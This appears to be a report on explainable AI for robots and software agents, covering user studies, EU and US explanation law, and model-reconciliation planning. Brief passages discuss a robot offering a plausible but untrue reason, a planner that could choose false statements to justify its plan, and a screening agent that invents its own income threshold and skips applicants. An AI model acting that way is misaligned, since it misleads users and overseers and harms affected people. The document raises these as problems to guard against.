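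An explanation's source is where its information came from. An explanation is introspective if it comes from the process that made the decision and keeps the concepts that process used. MYCIN's rule traces are introspective in this sense, even though the program did nothing like looking inward. Sheh and Monteath call an after-the-fact explanation a post-hoc rationalisation. Some explanations fall between the two. An introspective explanation isn't necessarily useful. Printing every weight and activation in a neural network would technically qualify as one, but nobody could understand it.

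An explanation can have attribute depth or model depth. An attribute explanation covers the system's use of the features of the current case, taking the model as given. It may only identify which features mattered, as SHAP scores do for a loan application, or it may describe how the system used them, as a readable rule does. A model explanation also covers how the model came to work that way, from its training data and background knowledge. Sheh and Monteath imagine a military robot that mistakes a turtle for a weapon. Highlighting the part of the image that misled the robot is an attribute explanation. Its operators would also want a model explanation of what in its training caused the mistake, because that may suggest where else it will happen.

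An explanation's scope can be justification or teaching. Justification here means explaining a particular decision or group of decisions, whereas Miller uses the word to mean arguing that a decision was good. A teaching explanation describes how the system decides in general, for example by showing other cases it treats as similar or by saying how much an input would have to change to alter the result. The system justifies one move when it says "I went to the storeroom because of its sign", and it teaches the colleague something they can use in the next building when it says "I try labelled rooms before unlabelled ones".

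Sheh and Monteath complained that researchers had largely ignored model and teaching explanations. These explanations matter more in open environments, where a person has to anticipate what the system will do somewhere it has never been.

### What people ask household robots

For *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) recruited 100 participants online to find out what people want to know from robots. Each participant watched four or five of 15 videos, averaging 35 seconds, of robots doing chores such as folding clothes, cooking shrimp and feeding a cat. They also read two of seven reports the researchers had written of what a robot had done while its owner was out. Participants wrote questions that the robot should be able to answer and rated the importance of each from 1 to 5.

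The researchers ended up with 1,893 questions, which the first author sorted into 12 categories. A second person independently sorted 96 of them and agreed with the first author on 79%.

| Category | Share | What the questions are about |
|---|---|---|
| Execution details | 21.4% | What the robot did, with which objects, where and how |
| Abilities | 12.6% | What else it can do, or whether it can do the task differently |
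| Assessment | 10.7% | Whether the task went well, was difficult or was done safely |
| Why | 9.8% | Reasons for an action, a failure or an alternative not taken |
| State of the environment | 8.1% | The condition or availability of things in the home |
| Time | 6.5% | How long something took or when it happened |
| How did you know | 6.4% | Where the robot's knowledge came from |
| Mental state | 6.2% | Its understanding, opinions or supposed emotions |
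| Potential issues | 6.1% | What it would do if something went wrong |
| How did you decide | 5.4% | How it settled on details, objects or priorities |
| Future actions | 4.3% | What it will do next or needs help with |
| Technical details | 2.7% | How it works and who controls it |

Most research on explainable robots focuses on why-questions, but these make up less than a tenth of the questions collected. Including "how did you know" and "how did you decide" brings questions about reasons to about 22%. The researchers had specifically asked for questions that would require the robot to explain itself, but many people still wanted plain facts, such as whether it had switched off the washing machine.

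Participants gave the rarer questions about potential issues the highest importance ratings, with an estimated average of 4.01, compared with 3.58 for why-questions and 3.53 for questions about mental states. These differences are statistically significant, but they are under half a point and smaller than the typical variation between participants' ratings. Participants also rated only the questions they had written. The ratings are therefore decent evidence that people want to know how a robot will handle trouble, but weaker evidence that they don't care about its reasons.

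People's questions also depended on what they could see. Execution details made up 36% of the questions about written reports, compared with 16% for the videos, which showed the robot at work. An owner who comes home to a finished job is in much the same position as the supervisor at Langley's debriefing. The 24 participants with more experience of robots devoted a smaller share of their questions to execution details (15.7%, compared with 23.3% for the other 76) and asked more about potential issues.

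Few of the scenarios involved a failure, which probably lowered the number of why-questions, since people have little to be puzzled about when a robot folds a shirt correctly. The participants also had no urgent need for the robot's help, as someone waiting for a first-aid kit would. None of them lived with the robot, and their questions might change if they did so for a few months.

Each category needs different data. A robot must have recorded the household's forks to tell its owner whether they are running low, and it needs a list of its abilities, or some way of predicting them, to answer questions about what it can do. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a language model without such information may invent an answer.

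### What people want from software agents

Recent studies of software agents have mainly questioned programmers and other technical users, who are more expert than the average owner of a household robot. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents. These agents may stop mid-task to ask permission to run a command. If the command deletes data or exposes a password, the finished code may show no sign of it.

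Among respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of their agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The survey also asked what would persuade respondents to give agents more autonomy, and in more than half of the responses they wanted agents to be bounded, observable or reversible. These are self-reports from volunteers, and only observability is closely related to explanation. But they suggest that people who supervise agents need to know what an action will do before they approve it, and that asking for their approval more often is unlikely to help.

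In *Useful but Unwieldy*, Catalan, Dizon and colleagues (2026) asked 36 software engineers and students about the chain of thought that some coding agents display. Participants valued it when the agent's output was wrong and they wanted to find out why. Otherwise, many thought it was too long, and one engineer described the agent as "talking to itself". Another couldn't follow reasoning that didn't match his own technical background. The researchers recommend displaying a short summary by default and the details on demand. Each participant saw only one example, and most worked at the same company, so the recommendation is worth testing but not yet established.

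People also have preferences about when an agent should check in with them. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents, of whom 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. A participant in *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025) wanted each request for confirmation to contain everything needed to decide, but warned that unnecessary information would overwhelm people.

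People who build these systems ask for much more. For *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people at a large technology company who had built systems of cooperating agents. One wanted to know what information the agents had fetched and why, how they had picked their tools, and how they had influenced one another. Another wanted to know what information an agent had at every moment, because errors could arise there. Some of the builders thought that, for ordinary users, it was more important to state clearly what a system can't do. This agrees with the household study, where abilities were the second most common subject.

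In *Less Interaction But More Explanation*, Jang and Sundar (2026) argue that an agent should lay out its planned steps before it starts, so that the user can correct a misunderstanding while that is still easy. During or after the task, it should disclose its assumptions and the least certain parts of its result. If several agents worked together, it should explain how they divided the work and settled disagreements, since users might otherwise mistake coordination for independent confirmation. Jang and Sundar also criticize ChatGPT's agent mode for displaying more steps than a user could reasonably review. Theirs is a position paper and reports no new experiment.

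### Four people ask about the same trip

Suppose the first-aid robot also bumps into a visitor on its way from the locked storeroom to the kitchen, and the visitor falls and sprains a wrist. The colleague who sent the robot is its user, the building's facilities manager is its operator, and the visitor is an affected bystander. An investigator looks into the accident. The table applies Sheh and Monteath's dimensions to these four people's questions and adds timing, which the dimensions leave out.

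| Who asks | What they ask | Source | Depth | Scope | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Where is the kit? Why did it take so long? | The log for facts; for reasons, after-the-fact may be enough (disputed below) | Attribute: the sign and the locked door | Justification: this trip | When the robot finds the door locked, and on its return |
| Operator | What will it do at the next locked door? Does it rely on signs? | Introspective if possible; otherwise after-the-fact and tested on other cases | Attribute and model: how it uses signs and where it learned to | Teaching: its general behaviour | Before use, at key points during a trip, and after many trips |
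| Investigator | Did it detect the visitor? Why didn't it stop? | Introspective, supported by the log | Attribute and model | Justification for the collision, then teaching about similar risks | Afterwards, from records made at the time |
| Bystander | Which way is it going? Why did it hit me? Did it film me? | The plan it is following, the log, and the investigator's findings | Attribute | Justification: this encounter | Before it moves close, and after the collision |

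Sheh and Monteath discuss investigators most directly. They swap the labels for depth and scope in their passage on forensic and compliance uses, but by their own definitions these uses need explanations with an introspective source and model depth. The scope is justification when someone wants the true reason for a decision, and teaching when they want to know what the system will do more generally.

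The bystander's row has the least evidence behind it. None of the studies above asked people how they would question someone else's robot, although several participants in the household study wondered about the cat. The question about filming has a parallel in *PrivWeb* (2025), where users of web agents wanted a summary of the agent's actions and wanted to know what data it had collected and how that data would be used. A visitor, who never agreed to use the robot, has at least as much reason to ask.

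Some of the questions don't fit the three dimensions well. "Where is the kit?" and "Did it film me?" can be answered with facts about the trip, without explaining a decision. Since execution details were the largest category in the household study, a system could satisfy Sheh and Monteath's requirements and still fail to answer what people ask most often.

### Where their needs conflict

The investigator wants everything the robot recorded, while the colleague wants a one-sentence explanation. More generally, Naik and colleagues write that details that help developers may confuse users, and that summaries written for users may leave out what an auditor needs. A summary with more detail underneath resolves much of this conflict, provided that both come from the same record. If a separate program writes the colleague's summary to sound reasonable, the colleague may later give the investigator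 an account of the trip that the log contradicts.

The robot's time is harder to divide between people. A long explanation at the storeroom door would delay the first-aid kit further, so *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) allows a briefer answer when time is short. The operator may want the robot to check in before it changes its route, but the person with the cut hand would probably rather it kept moving.

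Developers also have to design for the investigator's needs before an accident, because if they wait until afterwards to decide what to log, they won't have the records to explain it. One of the builders in Naik's study said that developers usually start thinking about transparency when things go wrong. Another described the "catch-22" of the title, which is that transparency matters for long-term trust, but potential customers first want proof that the system works.

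Better records can also harm the people in them. Continuous video would help the investigator determine whether the robot detected the visitor, but it would also capture everyone else in the corridor. The operator could delete the video after a short period unless someone reports an incident, or keep only the positions of the people the robot detected. Those positions wouldn't show whether the robot failed to detect someone, which may be what the investigator needs to know.

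### Is a plausible answer enough for the user?

Sheh and Monteath argue that an explanation for an ordinary user doesn't have to be introspective. They suggest it may even be better to choose an answer the user will understand or accept over one that is true, as long as it explains the robot's behaviour plausibly enough wherever the user is likely to observe it. In their example, someone asks a service robot why it went the long way around a building, and it answers that Fred told it to go that way last week.

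There is a reasonable case for this. Any decision is compatible with infinitely many explanations, and a true one may be too complicated to help anyone. People often explain their own actions without access to the process that produced them. If the colleague just wants to be comfortable with the robot, a simple story that matches its behaviour might be enough.

But the condition is much harder to meet in an open environment, because nobody can list the situations in which the user will observe the robot. Sheh and Monteath themselves warn that an after-the-fact explanation may hold only near the cases it was built from, and that in general the only way to find where it fails is to try more cases. A story about Fred may fit every trip so far and still lead the user to a wrong prediction in the next building.

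They also say that when someone uses an explanation to correct faults or predict the behaviour of a critical system, it's vital to know whether the explanation is introspective, and they concede that the end user may be unable to tell. They expect AI practitioners, software engineers and domain experts to care most about an explanation's source. But ordinary users of a general-purpose agent also do some of this predicting and correcting when they decide what to delegate, step in when the agent goes wrong and change their instructions afterwards. Participants in the household study gave their highest ratings to questions about what a robot would do in difficult situations, and an explanation that is merely convincing can't be relied on to answer those.

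Suppose the robot took the long way because it misread a sign as "No entry", and Fred's instruction had no effect. If the colleague is told that Fred's instruction was the reason, they will ask him to withdraw it and expect a faster trip next time. The robot will still go the long way, and the colleague won't know why. The true explanation, had it been available, would have been just as short as the false one.

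Sheh and Monteath are right that users rarely need to see how a decision process works. But a developer can shorten an answer without changing the reason it gives, so a simpler explanation doesn't have to be less truthful. When the true reason isn't available, the system can report what it knows and mark the rest as a guess. For example, the robot could say that it went to the storeroom first and that the storeroom had a sign reading "Supplies", but that it can't confirm the sign was the reason. Experiments are needed to find out whether people pay attention to such a warning.

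## What explanations do laws and technical standards require?

Some people who want an explanation are legally entitled to one. The two most relevant laws are the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data, and its AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risks. Their explanation rights concern decisions about a person, such as refusing a loan, so they fit a model that assesses loan applications better than an office robot.

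### The GDPR's right to an explanation

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. If the exception is based on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

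Article 15(1)(h) lets the person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision. Neither article mentions a right to have the decision explained. That right appears only in recital 71, part of the reasoning printed before the articles. Recitals are not binding on their own, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, although courts use them to interpret the articles. People could therefore doubt whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation.

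The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025) removed most of that doubt. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by the scoring company Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

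An Austrian court decided in 2019 that this information was insufficient. The city authority responsible for enforcing the decision took no action because it thought the company had done enough. CK went to court again, and the Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the company had to tell her. The expert listed her data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges of data that would have received the same value. The company would also have to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information.

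The Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and can contest the result. This duty applies however complex the system is. Providing only a complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because people could not easily understand either. For a credit profile, the Court suggested it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

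That suggestion is close to the contrastive explanation that Miller recommends, since CK would learn why she was refused rather than accepted. The words "actually applied" also require the explanation to be faithful. If the score that led to the refusal differed from the one CK received, Dun & Bradstreet has to explain how it calculated the score that led to the refusal, and a plausible account of the other score would not satisfy the judgment.

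CK may still be unable to tell whether the explanation is true. The Vienna court had worried that a company could supply false information without anyone noticing. The Court of Justice confirmed that CK can check her own data, but it didn't adopt the expert's method for checking the calculation.

### Trade secrets and other people's data

Dun & Bradstreet argued that its trade secrets entitled it to withhold further details. Austrian law generally denied access to personal data where access would reveal a business secret, but the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a country cannot decide in advance that secrecy prevails. A company that claims secrecy must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person requesting access may see. The same applies when an explanation would reveal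 other people's personal data.

Leaving the final decision to someone else does not necessarily exempt a company from the right. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the Court held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding about a contract, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that proposed amendments to the GDPR were still under negotiation.

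### Who owes what under the AI Act

The AI Act distinguishes a system's provider, who develops it and puts it on the market, from its deployer, who uses it. Articles 13 and 86 both concern high-risk systems but benefit different people.

The European Commission's *Article 13*, a consolidated text from July 2026, requires providers to enable deployers to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy and foreseeable risks. Where applicable, they must also describe any capabilities the system has for explaining its output, and how to collect, store and interpret its logs. Because of the words "where applicable", a provider must describe whatever explanation features exist but is not clearly obliged to build any particular one.

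Article 86 gives a right to the person affected. In the European Commission's *Article 86*, someone can claim an explanation from the deployer if all of these conditions hold:

- The deployer made a decision on the basis of the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than the systems in point 2, which covers critical infrastructure.
- The decision has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.
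- The person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The explanation must be "clear and meaningful" and cover the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. Annex III includes uses in recruitment, education, law enforcement and creditworthiness assessment.

Unlike the GDPR right, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be fully automated. If a bank employee refuses a loan after reading a model's score, the applicant can ask what part the score played. But Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so AlgoSoc expects the GDPR to limit the article's practical impact. It will probably be used mainly in cases where a person really did decide, with a system's help.

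Robots fall largely outside both articles. The visitor who sprained a wrist in the office corridor can't use Article 86, because the collision was not a decision the facilities manager made using an Annex III system. The 2026 amendments also removed machinery from the products to which Article 13 applies directly. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to the EU's machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

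### Did the Omnibus delay Article 86?

Those amendments are in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the AI Act was due to apply. It postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and the main duties of providers and deployers. Article 13 is in Section 2, so it now applies from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems in regulated products.

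Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the Omnibus did not postpone. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) treats 2 August 2026 as the starting date for the remaining provisions that were not postponed, so the right to an explanation already exists in law.

Article 86 probably has little practical effect yet. The rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk is in Section 1, so it does not apply until December 2027. Article 86 could be read to apply sooner, because it refers to systems "listed in Annex III" and that list already exists, but the amended Article 111(2) is a bigger obstacle. If a system is on the market before the high-risk rules start to apply, the Act covers its operators only if the design changes significantly after that date. Operators include deployers, and every system now in use is already on the market.

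The delay may therefore last well beyond 2027 for a private company that keeps using an unchanged system. The original Act already exempted such systems if they were launched before August 2026, and the Omnibus extended the exemption to systems launched in the following sixteen months. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

A court might read the exemption more narrowly. The recital that explains it mostly concerns letting providers keep selling the same model without new certification, which has little to do with an applicant's right to question a deployer. Agents built on language models also change often, and replacing the underlying model might count as a significant design change. Until a court decides, an applicant who wants an explanation of an automated decision has a much stronger case under the GDPR.

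### IEEE 7001 and vehicle recorders

Technical standards can be more specific about which questions a system should be able to answer. IEEE 7001-2021, a voluntary standard from the engineering association IEEE, covers the transparency of autonomous systems, including robots. It has separate scales for users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or other expert advisers. Each runs from 0 (no transparency) to 5.

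For users, Level 1 requires information about how the system generally works and what it will do in example situations. Level 2 adds interactive training material. At Level 3, users can ask the system for a brief, immediate explanation of what it has just done. At Level 4, they can also ask what it would do in a given situation. At Level 5, the system explains itself continuously and adapts to the user's needs.

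The colleague who asks the office robot why it took so long needs at least Level 3. The top-rated questions in the household study, about what a robot would do if something went wrong, belong at Level 4. The standard lets a system's designers or buyers choose a level for each group, so a robot could score well for investigators and badly for bystanders. A "Why did you do that?" button also doesn't show that the robot's answer is faithful.

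For cars, the law mainly requires data recording. EU rules require new cars to have an event data recorder, which saves data such as speed and braking from shortly before, during and after a collision. United Nations Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires another kind of record, showing when the system was switched on or off, asked the driver to take over or began an emergency manoeuvre. Some entries include a reason, such as the driver turning the wheel or an unplanned event.

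These records can help establish whether the driver or the system was in control. They are much less useful for explaining why the system acted as it did. An entry such as "unplanned event" could refer to many things on a road, and the required entries don't include what the system detected or which other manoeuvres it considered.

### Specific reasons in American credit law

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to explain credit refusals whether or not they used AI. The lender must give the specific principal reasons, either in the refusal or on request. It isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. This duty is narrower than the one in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* because the lender doesn't have to explain the procedure, but an applicant can act on a reason such as "too many recent missed payments".

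An ordinary rental application generally falls under the Fair Credit Reporting Act instead. A landlord who refuses someone because of a screening report must tell the applicant which company supplied it. The landlord must also say that this company did not make the decision and cannot give the specific reasons for it.

### An agent that screens tenants

Suppose a letting agency in the EU tells a general-purpose software agent to find a tenant for a flat by the end of the month. The agent writes an advert, answers 60 enquiries and buys credit scores. It searches the web for applicants' names, ranks the applicants, invites five to a viewing and emails refusals to the rest. One applicant asks why they were refused.

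| Duty | Who owes it to whom | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR: explain the credit score | The scoring company owes it to the applicant | If the refusal drew strongly on the score |
| GDPR: explain the refusal | The letting agency owes it to the applicant | If no person had a real part in the decision |
| AI Act, Article 86: explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision | The letting agency owes it to the applicant | If the system is high-risk under Annex III, probably not before December 2027 |
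| AI Act, Article 13: provide information for interpreting the system | The agent's provider owes it to the letting agency | If the agent is high-risk, from December 2027 |

The GDPR duties are the clearest, because losing a home is at least as serious as losing a €10 phone contract and nobody at the agency reviewed the refusals. The agency would also need an exception under Article 22 to let the agent refuse people on its own. If an employee had instead chosen from the agent's ranking, the SCHUFA judgment might still make the ranking an automated decision. However, that case concerned a score passed from one company to another, whereas this agent works inside the agency.

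The AI Act is harder to apply because Annex III doesn't list tenant screening as such. The European consumer organisation BEUC includes housing among the decisions that obscure algorithms make about consumers (*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making*, 2026), but the Omnibus added no high-risk uses (Reed Smith, *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*). An agent that judges whether applicants can pay is probably assessing creditworthiness, which is on the list, but one that ranks them by the tone of their emails may not be doing so. The Commission's guidance on classification was still a draft in mid-August (Kowalski, 2026).

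Arguing that screening was only a preparatory step in a larger errand probably won't help the agency, because Article 6 of the Act exempts some preparatory tasks but not systems that profile people. The provider has a better argument, because it may never have intended its general-purpose agent for credit checks. Under Article 25, a company that gives an existing system a new, high-risk purpose can become its provider. The letting agency might then have to write the instructions for a system it doesn't understand. A private person letting a spare room might not count as a deployer, since artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives a definition that excludes personal, non-professional activity.

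Even where a duty to explain clearly applies, no rule clearly establishes how far back in an agent's trajectory the explanation has to go. Suppose the agent found a news report about someone with the same name as the applicant, wrote "possible debt problems" in its notes, and used the note ten steps later in its ranking. The Court's phrase "actually applied" suggests that the agency must disclose the search. But the Court also ruled out a detailed description of every step, and it was considering a scoring procedure that a company had designed in advance.

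It's even less clear how the rules apply to some other choices. The agent may have decided on its own that tenants must earn three times the rent. The agency would presumably have to disclose that threshold, because it affected the result, but no rule clearly requires the agency to explain why the agent chose it. Or the agent may have stopped reading after 40 enquiries because it had enough good candidates. Applicant 52 would then have lost the flat without any assessment of her income or credit, and it's unclear whether that counts as an automated decision about her under Article 22.

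The Court's suggestion to tell people how different data would have changed the result is also hard to apply here. A scoring company can enter a higher income and run the formula again. But the agent might rank the applicants differently on a second run even with the same data, and the web pages it read may have changed.

All of these explanations depend on what records the agency has kept. The GDPR requires organisations to show that they comply, but it doesn't list which of an agent's actions they must log. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically and deployers to keep those logs for at least six months, but these duties have been postponed to December 2027. If the agency has saved only the final ranking, nobody may be able to discover that the debt problems belonged to someone else.

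## How can robots and vehicles explain their actions to people?

Few legal rights to an explanation cover a robot's choice of route, so designers mostly decide how the robot should explain that choice. Their options depend on how the robot makes decisions. If it plans by explicit search, they can base the explanation on the facts it used to compare routes. If a neural network controls it, the explanation has to come from a second program that observes the robot or from text that the network generates before it acts.

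### Model reconciliation

A sensible plan can look foolish to someone who doesn't know what the robot knows. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) treats explanation as a way to fix this mismatch. Here a "model" is a description of a planning problem, not a neural network. It lists the initial facts, the goal and the possible actions, with each action's preconditions, effects and cost. The robot plans with its own model, M_R, while the person judges the plan by a different one, M_H.

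Let C(π, M) be the cost of a plan π in model M, which is infinite if the plan would fail, and let C*(M) be the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. Model reconciliation then works like this:

- The robot chooses a plan that is optimal in its own model, so C(π, M_R) = C*(M_R).
- The plan puzzles the person if C(π, M_H) > C*(M_H), because they think a cheaper plan exists.
- The robot offers a set of corrections, E, which turns M_H into a corrected model, M′.
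- The explanation is complete if C(π, M′) = C*(M′), so the person no longer sees a better plan.

Every correction must agree with the robot's model. A minimal explanation uses the fewest corrections that do the job:

E_min = arg min |Γ(M′) Δ Γ(M_H)|, subject to C(π, M′) = C*(M′)

Here Γ(M) is the model M expressed as a set of separate statements, and Δ gives the statements that appear in only one of two sets. The formula therefore selects the explanation that changes the fewest statements in the person's model.

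Suppose that on a later errand the first-aid robot has a map and must carry a kit from the kitchen to the workshop. The short corridor scores 4 and the long one scores 7, where lower is better, but the robot takes the long one. Its colleague doesn't know that the short corridor is blocked, a lift is out of service and the floor outside a meeting room is wet. Neither the lift nor the wet floor is on either route.

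| What the robot tells the colleague | Cost of short corridor in the colleague's model | Cost of long corridor | Does the detour now look best? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 7 | No |
| The lift is out of service | 4 | 7 | No |
| The floor is wet | 4 | 7 | No |
| Both of these facts | 4 | 7 | No |
| The short corridor is blocked | ∞ | 7 | Yes |
| All three facts | ∞ | 7 | Yes |

All three facts are true and new to the colleague, but only the blocked corridor explains the detour, and hearing the other two would waste her time. To find the fact that matters, the robot can start from the colleague's model and try one correction at a time, then pairs if no single correction works. It stops as soon as its own plan is optimal in the corrected model.

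The explanation is selective and tailored to the recipient, as Miller recommends. It is also contrastive, but unusually, the robot doesn't have to identify which alternative the colleague had in mind, because its plan must be at least as good as every alternative in her corrected model.

That can make the explanation longer than necessary if she was thinking of one particular route. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), the person instead asks a contrastive question, which adds a constraint to the planning problem. If the colleague asks why the robot didn't go past reception, the planner can look for the best plan that goes past reception, and she can compare it with the original.

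Sometimes several explanations are equally short. If the short corridor contained both a jammed door and a pile of boxes, either would explain the detour, but the colleague might much prefer to hear about the boxes, because she can move them. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that users value such theoretically equivalent explanations differently, so counting corrections isn't enough to choose between them.

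A minimal explanation can also stop working when the person learns more. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of Fetch, a robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before driving, or it may topple over. Someone who doesn't know this will wonder why it tucks in its arm before carrying a block. The minimal explanation is that driving requires a tucked arm. But if the person then learns that driving also requires a lowered torso, the plan looks wrong again, because they don't know that tucking the arm also lowers the torso. The researchers call an explanation monotonic if no later correction can undo it, and in this case a monotonic explanation needs two statements instead of one.

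Finding the shortest explanation can take a long time, since every additional difference between the models doubles the number of possible sets of corrections. In one block-stacking problem, the search took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten. In an easier block-stacking problem, it took 2 and 48 seconds. The shortest explanations also varied in how many corrections they spared the listener. With ten differences, explanations in the block-stacking and planetary rover problems needed only one to three corrections. In a logistics problem with five differences, they needed four or all five.

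### What people made of the corrections

In a follow-up with the same main title, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), the researchers tested the idea on people using a mock search-and-rescue mission. Rubble had changed the layout of a building. A robot inside had the current map, while a commander outside had the old one.

In the first study, people played the robot and explained 12 plans by marking changes on the commander's map. The 12 participants who could say as much as they liked mostly marked every difference. Another 10 were told to use as little information as possible, and most of them gave minimal explanations like those the algorithm finds. So people can explain plans this briefly, but they don't necessarily do so unless asked. Participants were less sure that map changes were sufficient to explain a plan than that they were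 necessary. Many added comments in their own words, and some compared the costs of different routes.

In the second study, 27 people played the commander. They saw a plan on their outdated map and had to say whether it was the best possible or merely workable. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. Chakraborti and colleagues report that participants who asked for an explanation overwhelmingly judged the plan correctly. Most participants also found the explanations helpful and easy to understand.

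This is decent evidence that people can use such corrections. It is weaker evidence of how much the corrections helped, because the results cover only people who asked for an explanation, and some of them might have judged correctly without one. The task was also about as favourable to the method as possible, because the researchers knew exactly what was on both maps and every difference between them was a piece of rubble.

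The same study also tested having the robot do what the person expects, so that no explanation is needed. The robot's best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections. Plans that made sense on the commander's map needed no corrections but had a cost of 16. A compromise plan needed one correction and had a cost of 8.5. Participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when a plan was optimal on their map, perhaps because they weren't certain of their own route-finding.

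That last result is a problem for the theory, which assumes that the person can work out the best plan as well as the robot can. Someone who can't may still be puzzled after hearing every relevant fact.

### Guessing what the person knows

Model reconciliation needs a copy of the person's model. The 2017 paper assumes that the robot has one, in the same format as its own, but acknowledges that in practice the robot would have to learn it. The office robot has probably never discussed corridors with its colleague, so it could wrongly assume that she knows about the blockage and leave out the only fact that explains the detour. The formula would still give an answer, but one suited to someone who already knew about the blockage.

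If there are only three facts, the robot can mention all of them or ask what she knows. But in an open environment, nobody can list everything a person might believe about a building. She may think that the robot can't open doors, that it has to stay out of the kitchen during lunch, or that the kit is in a different room. The robot could keep a list of likely misunderstandings and update it from her questions, but it can only reconcile differences it can represent.

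The robot's own model may also be wrong. If someone cleared the short corridor ten minutes ago, "the short corridor is blocked" still accurately explains the robot's plan, even though the corridor is now open. The explanations only correct the person's model to match the robot's, even when the person is right. Chakraborti and colleagues do allow the person to correct the robot in a further conversation. In a building the robot barely knows, those corrections may be more useful than the robot's explanations.

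They also point out that if designers dropped the rule that corrections must agree with the planner's own model, the planner could deceive people by searching for whichever false statement makes its plan look best. For example, a robot that took the long way because of a programming error might tell a colleague that the short corridor was blocked, because that was the shortest explanation that would satisfy them. The theory doesn't prevent this, so someone has to enforce the rule.

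### Explaining in the listener's words

Explanation is harder when the robot's model contains no statement like "the short corridor is blocked". The robot may predict the results of its actions with a neural network or a simulator whose internal numbers mean nothing to the colleague. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020) developed a way to explain such a system's plans in terms that the user supplies.

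The user first lists concepts they think matter, such as "the door is open" or "the floor is dry". For each concept, the researchers train a classifier, a program that detects whether the concept is true in a given state of the system. The user then proposes an alternative plan. The system simulates this plan, which either fails or works less well than the system's own.

Suppose the colleague asks why the robot didn't enter the short corridor, and its simulator predicts that entering would fail. The method looks for a missing precondition, meaning something that has to be true for the action to work:

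- It lists the concepts that are false at the moment of failure, perhaps "the door is open", "the lights are on" and "the corridor is empty".
- It samples similar states in which entering the corridor succeeds.
- If entering succeeds in a state with the lights off, it removes "the lights are on" from the list, because lighting can't be necessary.
- It continues until it has used up its samples, then offers a remaining concept as the explanation.

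If "the door is open" is the only concept left, the robot can tell the colleague that it couldn't enter because the door was shut. If no concepts are left, her vocabulary can't explain the failure. The obstacle might be a raised threshold that she never thought to mention. This result is useful because the system can then ask for more concepts instead of giving the closest available explanation.

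When a plan would work but its cost is too high, the method looks for concepts that explain the cost. The researchers give an example from *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which a character has to get past a skull to reach a key. They added an attack action to the game, and the system can explain that attacking while the skull is on the left costs at least 500. The system's own plan is to jump over the skull, which costs 20, so this explanation is enough to justify jumping.

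The method also estimates how likely each explanation is to be right, because classifiers make mistakes and samples can be misleading. In one case from *Montezuma's Revenge*, it identified the correct concept but gave it a probability of only 0.51. The concept was true in so many states that its presence whenever the action worked was only weak evidence for the explanation.

Sreedharan and colleagues tested the explanations on graduate students. For failed actions, 19 of 20 students preferred an explanation that included the missing precondition over one that only identified the failed action. For costs, 16 of 20 preferred the explanation with concepts over a list of each step's cost.

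Another experiment used a version of the box-pushing game *Sokoban* in which players had to turn on a switch first. Whenever a player broke a rule, the game restarted and showed an explanation. The 23 players who received explanations with concepts finished in an average of 44 seconds and 36 steps. Another 25 received saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a neural network, and took 134 seconds and 53 steps.

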